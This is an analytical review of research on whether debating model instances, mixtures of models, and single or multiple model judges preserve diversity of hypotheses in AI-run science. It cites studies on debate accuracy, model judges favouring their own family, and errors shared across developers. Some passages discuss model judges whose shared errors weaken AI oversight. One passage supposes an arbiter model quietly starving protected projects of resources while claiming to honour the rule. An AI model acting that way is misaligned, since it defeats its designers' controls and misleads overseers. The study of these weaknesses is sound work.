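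Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected the results of nine studies, including that of Zhang and colleagues. They covered 516 arrangements of cooperating agents, only some of which were debates. The group beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the group was compared with separate answers combined by vote or a similar rule. Overall, the groups were 4.2 points less accurate than alternatives that had several attempts or a matched budget. The gap was only 1.2 points in the two studies that set equal limits on some resource, such as the amount of reasoning.

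The average gap of 4.2 points should not be taken as typical of all such systems, because six of the nine studies set out to test earlier claims sceptically and Zhang and colleagues supplied more than a third of the arrangements. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes their comparison with self-consistency as one without matched resources. Leaving that comparison out reduces the average gap to 2.9 points. One study found a small advantage for the groups, but their costs and those of the single agents were only roughly matched.

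A new experiment in the same paper measured the computation directly. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. Each debate took 15 calls to the model, but because the copies also had to read one another's messages, it used about as much computation as 22 separate answers. Debate was right 56.7 per cent of the time, while a vote among 16 separate answers used less computation and was right 58.1 per cent of the time. The difference could be due to chance, and the experiment can rule out only a large advantage for debate.

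Debate did clearly affect agreement. After debating, the five copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of the questions (41 of 250), compared with 2.4 per cent (six) for five separate answers. A research director who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled nearly seven times as often by the debate. Even when the copies received messages from a debate about a different question, accuracy changed little, at 55.0 per cent.

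### Evidence that only some instances have

All the copies in that experiment read the same question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when instances share all the relevant evidence, no conversation between them can add information about the answer, although it can help them use what they have. A debate could add information if each instance knew something the others didn't, for example if one team had the autopsies and another had the water samples.

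A second test gave the copies that opportunity. Each of five copies saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six that favoured the right one. A single instance with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. After debating, the copies chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. A vote among a similar number of isolated answers did much worse, at 1 per cent. All five copies mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6 per cent of cases.

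Agreement then made the mistake hard to correct. When a copy and the four others had all named the wrong candidate, it abandoned that answer 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when the messages it received came from an unrelated case. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of one small model on an artificial task, and a stronger model might share its evidence properly. But giving instances different evidence is not enough unless something also makes them report what the others lack.

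### Copies and mixtures

Debates between different models do somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues repeated four of their debate methods, changing only the model, which they chose at random from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent spoke. The figures are average accuracy over the nine question sets.

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
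| Exchange-of-Thoughts | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

The mixture beat the average of the two models every time and beat the better model in three of the four methods. Most of the gain came from questions that only one of the models could answer. The mixture also did badly on questions that neither could answer, as one would expect if the models shared a blind spot.

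GPT-4o-mini reasoning alone, step by step, is the strongest alternative to the mixtures, but the table omits it. It averages 77.0 per cent in the figures Zhang and colleagues report, slightly more than the best mixture. The comparison is a little unfair to the mixture, because the agents in the simplest debates were not told to reason step by step, and they did better when they were. Still, an operator with access to both models would gain little from this kind of debate over having the better model reason step by step alone.

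Making models' errors less correlated doesn't guarantee a better result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi paired Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B and found that the correlation between the models' right and wrong answers fell by 0.175, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. The three-model groups that Yang and colleagues tested gained far more. Mixing models gives a group the chance to correct more errors, but whether it does depends on how accurate the members are and how they combine their answers.

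### Playing a dissenter and being one

Organisations have long tried to manufacture disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three kinds of advocate with people who really disagreed. The group knew that one kind of advocate privately agreed with the assigned position and that another privately disagreed, but didn't know what the third thought. People produced more and better solutions when a minority really disagreed than with any of the three advocates.

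Even an advocate who believed in her assigned position did worse than a dissenter nobody had appointed. So a lack of belief cannot fully explain the difference, and being known to play a role seems to reduce a dissenter's influence. In an earlier study by Nemeth's group, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an extract from a book by Nemeth, describes one such experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. In some groups a third person argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He used the same scripted arguments in both conditions, so that only his reason for arguing differed. The participants then listed their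 thoughts, and the researchers separated original thoughts from those that repeated someone else's.

If sincere and assigned dissenters make identical arguments, any difference in their effect has to come from what listeners believe about the speaker. It is unclear whether the same would be true of instances of a model. An operator could pass on an objection without saying it was assigned, and the instance reading it could not tell. An experimenter could test whether the label matters by giving instances the same objection, presented as a colleague's considered view in half the cases and as an assigned role in the other half, and comparing how many new hypotheses each group generates.

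In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth explains the difference by saying that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". She also gives an example of assigned dissent that works. After deciding to buy a stock, an investment firm has someone spend several days writing the case against the purchase and then defend it under questioning. She says this is "like a clone of authentic dissent". A superintelligence could easily do the same for every hypothesis it considered.

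A real dissenter's disagreement is also evidence in itself. Suppose a group thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the toxin is the cause, and a competent colleague would dissent 20 per cent of the time if it were and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. Her dissent is three times as likely if the toxin is not the cause, so it lowers the odds on the toxin from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of 57 per cent. An instance told to dissent would do so either way, so its dissent alone leaves the probability at 80 per cent, and only the quality of its objections can change that.

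A system can recover some of that lost evidence by attacking every hypothesis equally hard. If instances told to refute the toxin hypothesis find only minor objections, while instances told to refute the virus hypothesis find a decisive one, the difference favors the toxin hypothesis. But if they all misread the antibody test, those attacking the virus hypothesis will find an objection that seems decisive but is false.

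### Whether persistence needs conviction

The remaining argument for real dissent is that it lasts for years after the first disagreement. A scientist as committed to an idea as Alexander du Toit was to continental drift will look for a fault in any experiment that seems to refute it. According to this argument, an instance merely told to defend the idea has no reason to try so hard and will give up once the evidence looks bad.

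In *Rational Endorsement* (2018), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that such persistence doesn't require belief. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous. Ellie also thinks this is the more likely theory, but few people are working on the alternative, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other. So she spends years publishing in favour of the alternative and defending it against objections, while admitting outside work that she doesn't believe it.

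In Fleisher's account, a researcher who endorses a theory is disposed to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans her research around it, and stays committed to it despite strong contrary evidence. She must regard the theory as a live option, meaning that she does not know it to be false, and she must aim to promote healthy inquiry. It is irrational to believe a theory one thinks is probably false, but Fleisher holds that it can be rational to endorse it, because the community learns more when somebody does. Objections sometimes turn out to be mistaken, and nobody discovers this if everyone drops a theory at the first serious objection.

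An operator could write much of this into an instance's instructions. For example, the operator can tell 200 instances to defend the virus, plan experiments around it and keep going through a fixed number of failures, and can specify which result should make them stop. The supervisor in Station did something like this when it held agents to their chosen directions, and a system that assigns hypotheses at random can tell each instance to keep the hypothesis it drew.

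Endorsement may even help with a shared mistake, such as the misread antibody test that made all the instances working on the virus hypothesis give up together. An instance instructed to keep defending that hypothesis would have to explain the negative result, and the obvious way is to ask whether the test is reliable. This will expose the shared error if the model's weights let it recognise the fault once it looks. Otherwise, the instance will be right to persist but will never find out why.

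Fleisher's requirement that a theory be a live option limits which hypotheses the instances can endorse. Ellie could endorse the signalling theory because someone had proposed it and nobody knew it was false. Instances that take it as established that a tissue is sterile will treat the hypothesis that a bacterium lives there as ruled out, so they would not meet the requirement. An operator could order some of them to defend it anyway, but then the hypothesis would have come from the operator.

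Fleisher's view is also in tension with Nemeth's results. Ellie falls between the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate because she chose her position freely but doesn't believe it. If her colleagues learned this, they might take her arguments less seriously, as people did with an appointed advocate. *A Defense of Endorsement* answers a related worry by arguing that endorsement can be perfectly sincere because it deceives no one. That answers the charge of dishonesty, but colleagues who know the convention might still respond as they would to someone playing a role. Nemeth's experiments measured how dissent affects the people who hear it, whereas Fleisher is mainly concerned with how commitment affects the person doing the work. An assigned instance could therefore gather evidence for the virus as persistently as Ellie and still do less than a real opponent to make the other 800 instances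 think of something new.

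## Does a single final arbiter undo the diversity beneath it?

An operator can order 200 instances to keep defending the virus hypothesis, but those instances still need patients, assays and computing time to test it. In a single system, one process probably decides whether they get them, and this final arbiter may run on the same weights as the instances it judges. If it funds only the hypotheses it finds plausible, a thousand instances that disagree will do much the same research as a thousand that agree.

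The arbiter can narrow the research at three stages. When it allocates resources, it determines which hypotheses get tested. When it reviews work in progress, it can stop a project before there is enough evidence to judge it. When it accepts a result, it determines what the other instances treat as settled. Funding a bad idea wastes only a trial, but refusing or stopping a good one may lose it permanently, as happened in Zollman's simulations. Accepting a false result, such as that a certain tissue is sterile, misleads every later project that relies on it.

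The arbiter also affects what the instances propose, if their training rewards them for its approval. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers already use language models to select training data. Suppose one proposal in ten concerns an unusual cause of the disease, and the arbiter approves 20 per cent of these and 60 per cent of the conventional ones. If each round of training makes the instances propose the two kinds in the proportions the arbiter last approved, the odds of an unusual proposal fall by two-thirds each round, from 1:9 to 1:27, 1:81 and 1:243. After three rounds, only 0.4 per cent of proposals are unusual. Even if the arbiter then became fair to unusual ideas, it would make little difference, because it would hardly ever see one.

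### One judge or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how the arrangement of fallible judges affects which projects go ahead. It compares polyarchies, where any of several judges can approve a project, with hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge approves 60 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones.

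| Arrangement | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 20% |
| Two independent judges, either can approve | 84% | 36% |
| Two independent judges, both must approve | 36% | 4% |
| Two judges with identical errors, under either rule | 60% | 20% |
| Five independent judges, any can approve | 99% | 67% |

When either judge can approve, a good idea fails only if both reject it, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Two judges with identical errors always give the same verdict, so they are equivalent to a single judge whichever rule they follow.

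Adding approvers lets in bad ideas as well as good ones. If 100 of 1,000 ideas are good, a second independent approver adds 24 good ideas and 144 bad ones to those a single judge would approve. This is worthwhile if the gain from testing a good idea is more than six times the loss from testing a bad one. If the gain is smaller, requiring both judges to agree is better than having one, because it removes 144 bad ideas and only 24 good ones. Ignoring the cost of judging, a lone judge is therefore never better than both alternatives. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) include that cost and work out how large such bodies should be and how much consensus a committee should require.

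Partly correlated judges fall in between. If each approves with probability p and their verdicts correlate at ρ, both approve with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 among model judges. If that holds for good and bad ideas alike, accepting whatever either of two judges approves passes 75 per cent of good ideas and 30 per cent of bad ones, and the second judge adds about three fifths as many approvals as an independent one would. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that accounting for shared errors removed an apparently significant difference between two systems in up to 28 per cent of comparisons.

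The best rule depends on the stage. A laboratory that wants to miss few good ideas can let either judge start a project but require both to accept its result. The rule for stopping matters because a long project faces it repeatedly. Suppose a good but slow project has an 80 per cent chance of passing each yearly review, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent from year to year. Its chance of surviving five reviews is 33 per cent with one reviewer, but 82 per cent if it stops only when two independent reviewers both vote to stop it. A bad project with a 40 per cent chance of passing each review would survive five years 1 per cent of the time with one reviewer and 11 per cent with two.

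A single arbiter also makes the outcome depend on how good that arbiter is. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) concluded that the quality of appointed managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. An excellent decision maker does a lot of good in such a system, and a poor one presumably does a lot of harm. A superintelligent arbiter might approve 95 per cent of good ideas and 2 per cent of bad ones, which beats both of the two-judge arrangements in the table. But if the good ideas it rejected were always of one kind, such as those that contradict the textbooks, submitting more of them would never get one approved.

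### Whether model judges favour models like themselves

The arbiter's errors matter most when the instances share them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* whether language models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

They needed a measure of resemblance that didn't simply reward accuracy, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. Their measure, CAPA, works on multiple-choice questions. It first calculates how often two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. It then calculates how often they would agree by chance, if they were independent but as accurate as they are, and expresses the excess as a share of the most it could be:

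CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.7 on average, and each question has ten options. By chance, they would both be right 49 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong option 1 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 9), so they would agree 50 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 65 per cent of the time, CAPA is 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree.

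Each of 39 models answered 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. Nine models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in its own family, as right, and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had been right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent.

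Across all the models, a judge's scores correlated with its similarity to the model it was scoring, at 0.84 on average. Accuracy explains much of this, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble a good judge more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. The effect was strongest in the smaller judges.

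CAPA treats every question as equally difficult, which can make models' mistakes look more correlated than they are. If two models always get the same half of the questions right, and on the rest are each right 40 per cent of the time, independently and with their wrong answers spread evenly, they will agree on 60 per cent of all questions and score 0.2, even though they share only which questions they find hard. CAPA also counts agreement on right answers, which is why *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports generally lower figures from a measure that uses only questions both models got wrong.

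Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, controlled for question difficulty when measuring how often 18 models failed together. For each pair of models, they estimated each question's difficulty from how often the other models failed it, then counted the pair's shared failures beyond what that difficulty predicted. They gave more weight to shared failures on easy questions, which are a stronger sign of a common flaw. They then tested whether three judges were too generous to models that shared their failures, meaning that a verdict of "correct" was less reliable for those models than for others. The rank correlation between shared failure and excess generosity was 0.51 on new questions in law and business and 0.44 on mathematics problems.

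This supports Goel and colleagues' conclusion with a better measure, but the result is somewhat fragile. The plain correlation between two models' errors did not predict generosity, and the mathematics result was statistically significant for only one of the six weightings that Kuai and colleagues tried. A majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7 per cent of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1 per cent. Also penalising judges that shared failures raised it only to 88.2 per cent, so knowing which judges were alike had almost no practical use.

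### How large the bias is

Other researchers have looked for a simpler bias, towards models from the judge's own family. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge one another's answers in pairs, with no model judging its own. They compared the marks that each family's answers got from different judges. A common mistake is to compare a judge's marks for its own family with its marks for the rest, which makes a strong family's judge look biased even if it is fair. Every family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three.

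In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which used two judges, found no consistent advantage for either judge's own family.

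The two tests closest to judging hypotheses suggest that judges favor their own model family, but often by too little to change which model wins. In *Re-Search* (2026), which concerns research ideas, each judge rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but every judge ranked GPT-5.4 first, and one ranked its own family last. In *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel a model's output is, four models came from the same company as one of the judges, and none of them fell in the ranking when that judge was removed.

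A small bias can still decide close contests. Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of one well-known leaderboard. An arbiter choosing among hundreds of proposals of similar merit would face many contests just as close.

The bias probably arises because judges favour familiar text, and for unusual hypotheses that is more worrying than the size of the bias. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. Each judge found text from its own family about twice as probable per word fragment, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent. They present this result as a description, not as proof of cause. But if familiarity does earn higher marks, a hypothesis that contradicts the judge's training data starts at a disadvantage, whoever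 proposes it.

An arbiter also can't easily reward an answer that is better than its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake. These results are partly due to using a fixed answer key. A judge that reads arguments can change its verdict, but only if it recognises a good argument for something it considers false.

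The same researchers simulated 20 employers who each chose a language model at random to screen job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' interview decisions had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the result shows that having many approvers can help little when their judgements are alike.

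Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models resembled one another more. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how much each resembled models from other developers in the same group. The trend was stronger among models with post-training. Faulty questions could explain some of the rise, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the official key wrongly marks as a mistake. If the rise is real, a more capable arbiter would be better at catching most errors but no better at catching the ones it shares with the instances.

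An arbiter that resembles its teams also seems to teach them less well. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones across 15 tasks. The larger models started at 75.1 per cent accuracy and gained 7.4 points on average. They gained more on tasks where the two models had been less alike (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). Some of the gain came from knowledge that only the smaller model had, and an arbiter with the same weights as its teams has no such knowledge to pass on.

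### What several standards would add

The argument so far assumes that an idea is equally good whoever judges it, but researchers may have different aims. Michelini and Osorio's *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* gives the example of photosynthesis. Justus von Liebig proposed a model in 1843 because he wanted better crops, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later researchers with other aims built on parts of both.

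In their simulation, 30 scientists explore 1,024 possible approaches to a problem, each consisting of ten yes-or-no choices whose values depend on one another. With probability d, the scientists disagree about how good a particular combination of choices is and split into two to five camps. At each step, every scientist tries changing one choice and keeps the change if it improves her approach by her own standard. She then looks at what her colleagues have shared and adopts anything she likes better.

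Suppose one team wants to cure the patients quickly and another wants to know how the disease works. The first team tries growing samples at an odd temperature, sees that this doesn't help any patient, and moves on. The second team might have found the method invaluable, because it allows the bacterium to grow. Michelini and Osorio call this proxy serendipity: a scientist finds something she doesn't value but someone else needs. This can happen only if she reports approaches she has rejected.

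When all scientists reported everything to each other, communities whose members had moderately different standards (a d of about 0.3) eventually did better than even the best arrangement of communities with a single standard, though the single-standard communities led for the first 30 to 40 steps. The advantage disappeared if scientists could divide into only two camps. When scientists reported only the approaches they had adopted, and only to their neighbours, the diverse communities lost much of what they had found.

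This result depends on how Michelini and Osorio define success. Each scientist scores the approach she ends up with by her own standard, and the community's success is the average of those scores. When Michelini and Osorio instead picked one standard as correct and scored everybody by it, diverse communities never did better, and the more diverse they were, the worse they did. The question of what causes a disease presumably has one correct answer, so at first sight the model favours a single arbiter with the right standard.

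But that test also scores the average scientist, and a search needs only one scientist to succeed. A community in which one member has found the true cause and 29 are pursuing something else would score badly despite having made the discovery. The simulation does not test whether diverse standards make it more likely that somebody finds the best approach. Its more useful lesson for a single system is that an arbiter should keep what it rejects. It can record every failed attempt and have instances with other aims search the record. Michelini and Osorio point out that human scientists have little reason to write up their failures, but a single system could require every instance to do so.

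### Journals, funders and proof checkers

One reply is that human science has powerful arbiters too. A few agencies fund much of the research in some fields, a few journals confer most of the prestige, and the same senior scientists often advise both. Reviewers trained in the same tradition may reject the same unusual proposal. But human scientists can usually try again elsewhere. If five funders judge independently, and each approves 60 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones, then 99 per cent of good ideas will find a funder, as will 67 per cent of bad ones. Real funders are not independent, so the advantage of having several is smaller than this, but a single arbiter that gives the same answer to every resubmission does not provide it at all.

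Another reply is that in some fields the arbiter's opinion hardly affects which results are accepted. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, will accept a correct proof even from a source the arbiter thinks foolish. A decisive experiment can similarly settle a question regardless of the arbiter's opinion. If instances could submit their work straight to the checker, the arbiter would have no power over whether it was accepted.

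The arbiter would still choose what to test. Suppose it ranks 1,000 hypotheses and has the money for 50 experiments. If the true hypothesis is ranked 400th, it won't be tested, even if the experiments are perfect. With proofs, someone must decide which statements deserve weeks of effort, and whether the formal statement captures the question people care about. Most experiments also need interpretation, and an arbiter that misreads the antibody test will record the virus hypothesis as refuted. This reply therefore works best where checking takes so few resources that the system can test almost everything.

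### Protecting minority projects

A designer could also limit the arbiter's power over unpopular projects. The simplest way is to reserve a fixed number of instances, for example 50 of the 1,000, for hypotheses that the arbiter would otherwise reject. The designer would still need a way to choose which rejected hypotheses to support, and if the arbiter chooses, its taste will still influence which ones are pursued.

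A lottery avoids this. Suppose the arbiter approves 60 of 100 good ideas and 180 of 900 bad ones, as before, and the system then funds a random tenth of the rejected ideas. It gains 4 good ideas and 72 bad ones, or 18 bad for each good. A second independent judge does much better, adding 24 good ideas and 144 bad ones, or 6 bad for each good. But a second judge with the same weights might add nothing, while the lottery gives every idea on the list a chance, however implausible the arbiter rates it. Like Thompson sampling, though, a lottery can't draw an idea that nobody has proposed.

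Delayed verdicts protect projects that start slowly. The good project that had a 33 per cent chance of surviving five yearly reviews would have an 80 per cent chance if it faced only one, at the end of the fifth year. But every bad project would also run for five years, when yearly reviews would have stopped 60 per cent of them at the first review. Setting the date in advance ensures that the disagreement ends, as Zollman's transient diversity requires.

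All of these arrangements last only as long as the arbiter lets them. But if it adopts one because it knows its own judgement is sometimes wrong, that reason will be just as good years later, so a consistent arbiter would keep the arrangement.

The evidence will often seem to count against the rule, though. Suppose the system supports five protected projects a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of an important discovery, and that one discovery would repay the cost of hundreds of failures. The rule is well worth having, but the first 50 projects, ten years' work, have a 61 per cent chance of producing no important discovery. An arbiter that judged the rule by its results would probably cancel it. Even if the arbiter had only a 10 per cent chance of cancelling the rule each year, the protection would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

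The arbiter can also make the protection useless without formally cancelling it. It can put the protected instances last in the queue for laboratory time, or retrain them until they no longer find their hypothesis credible. It may not think this breaks the rule if it sincerely considers the project's requests less urgent than others.

The reserved budget is firmly protected only if someone or something other than the arbiter controls it. A second process could hold the budget, and the arbiter would need its agreement to take any back. But if that process runs on the arbiter's weights, the two will tend to judge the same projects hopeless, so requiring both to agree adds little protection. A human institution or a differently trained model would protect the budget better, but the system would then no longer have a single final arbiter.

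A mechanical lock can protect a project from the arbiter without a second judge. For example, a program that the arbiter cannot alter could release computing time to the project until a fixed date. The program makes no judgments, so it shares none of the arbiter's errors, but it also can't stop a project that should end early, for instance because an experiment is harming patients. A designer would want an exception for such cases. Whoever decides when the exception applies can end the project, so the arbiter should not make that decision either.

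## Is diversity across separate developers any deeper?

A designer who puts a differently trained model in charge of a protected budget is counting on that model to make different mistakes. Models from rival companies can still go wrong in the same places, even though each company chooses its own data and post-training and can pursue an unpopular idea without another's permission.

### When two models are both wrong

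Kim and colleagues measured how often two models make the same mistake. They looked only at questions both models got wrong, so that shared correct answers wouldn't inflate the figure, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

One set of answers came from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, where 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with four options. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the actual average was 60 per cent. A second set came from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Agreement there averaged 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 per cent of the pairs on HELM.

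Coming from the same company raised agreement between two models by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer. By the study's estimates, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they pick the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 per cent. Goel and colleagues found the same tendency with their own measure. As developers improve their models, the remaining mistakes seem to become more alike, and those are the mistakes for which someone would want a second opinion.

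Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22 per cent of the HELM questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. This agreement is hard to explain, since Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A customer who consulted both for safety would in effect have received only one opinion.

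The chance figures are probably too low a baseline, though, because examiners write wrong options to be tempting. If one of three wrong options reflects a popular misconception and attracts 60 per cent of the people who err, while the others attract 20 per cent each, two unrelated people who both err will choose the same wrong option 44 per cent of the time. The study didn't test people on the same questions, so it can't show how much of the models' agreement comes from their common origin and how much from tempting options.

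Models sometimes appear to share an error because the test's answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, each with nine wrong options. If the models had guessed, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23 to 100 per cent. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. The paper concludes that the models agreed in such cases because the test was flawed. Bad answer keys could inflate agreement among accurate models in particular, but they don't explain why models from the same company agree more than models from different companies.

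### Hypotheses from several companies

Multiple-choice questions test judgement rather than invention. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to the work of a research community. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 recent papers, 50 from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In each of ten separate runs, each model proposed one new hypothesis to extend each paper. The researchers then compared the embeddings of hypotheses about the same paper.

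| Papers | Same model, repeated | Different models, same company | Different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Biology | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Switching to a different model, even one from the same company, accounts for most of the small drop in similarity. Switching companies as well lowers it by only another 0.02. Hypotheses about different papers had a similarity of 0.39 in materials science and 0.30 in biology, so the measure is sensitive to subject matter.

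In another task, which had one right answer, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. The similarity between different companies' models on this task was 0.77 and 0.81. Bisht and colleagues expected the open-ended task to produce much more variety, but it produced only somewhat more.

They also calculated the effective number of distinct hypotheses in a set of ten, using the same kind of entropy measure that Yang and colleagues applied to groups of agents. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. In biology the count rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Even ten hypotheses about ten unrelated papers scored only 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology, so those scores are a more realistic maximum than ten. Using ten models instead of one closed about a fifth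 of the gap to that maximum in materials science and about a tenth in biology.

The experiment needs a human baseline but has none. The prompt asked for a hypothesis grounded in a gap or open question that the paper identifies. If a paper says a material was tested only at room temperature, ten materials scientists might well all propose heating it. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to similarity scores without a matched baseline applies here too. Several of the models were also small, such as GPT-5 Nano, and several ran at a low reasoning setting, which may matter given another study's findings.

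For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review), mainly in biology and medicine. They extracted each preprint's puzzle and background, removed anything that revealed its hypotheses, and asked 26 models from eight developers to propose hypotheses. They then invited the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate the models' hypotheses, and 6,749 did.

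Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies. They suggest that architectures, training text and post-training methods may have converged across the industry. Models without a reasoning stage produced hypotheses that closely resembled one another. Reasoning models differed more, both from those models and from each other, and model size alone did not explain the increase. This evidence suggests that someone who wants varied hypotheses would do better to choose reasoning models than to choose models from different companies.

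Every model from all eight developers proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors, who proposed them only occasionally. This was true even of agents that could search the web. A null hypothesis claims that something has no effect, for example that the water in a well has nothing to do with a disease. A community that never proposes the null may spend years studying how the water causes the disease without asking whether it does. Bao and colleagues think the gap exists because journals prefer positive findings and failed experiments stay in notebooks, so the text that every developer collects contains few nulls. If they are right, a ninth developer's models would have the same gap if it used the same journals.

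The comparison somewhat favours the humans. Their hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have settled on a null hypothesis only after seeing their results, whereas the models saw only the puzzle.

### The second most obvious answer

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a much simpler method that needs no embeddings. It gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, so anyone can check whether two answers match. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees and hammer 95 per cent of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. The 87 models from the major developers were at least as uniform as the whole group, so small and obscure models were not the cause.

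Models that avoided the obvious answer mostly gave the same alternative. Mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95 per cent of the inventors other than Edison. So a second developer whose model avoids the favourite hypothesis may just get the usual second choice. If nearly all models propose the toxin and the rest all propose the virus, the dietary deficiency still goes uninvestigated.

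Psychologists have recorded the first examples that came to people's minds in 20 of the same categories, so the models can be compared with people. The most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers on average and 36 per cent of the people's. In the 14 categories with full records, Parikh gave each model a single vote and found an effective number of 2.2 answers among the models, compared with 8.9 among the people. The comparison is inexact because the people were listing as many examples as they could, and they were American undergraduates around 2004. Asked for a country, 66 per cent of them named the United States, which hardly any model did. A shared origin narrows people's answers too, and the gap in diversity would probably have been larger with a more varied human group.

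Models from the same family did resemble each other, but in their unusual answers. For each model, Parikh set aside the most common answers and found which other model shared the most of the rest. This closest match was a relative for 56 of the 93 models that had one in the study, compared with about 43 expected from each model's general tendency to avoid popular answers. The other studies may have found such weak company effects because an average over all answers mostly reflects the common ones, on which every company's models agree. A search depends on the rare answers, so adding a second developer's model may help more than its average similarity suggests.

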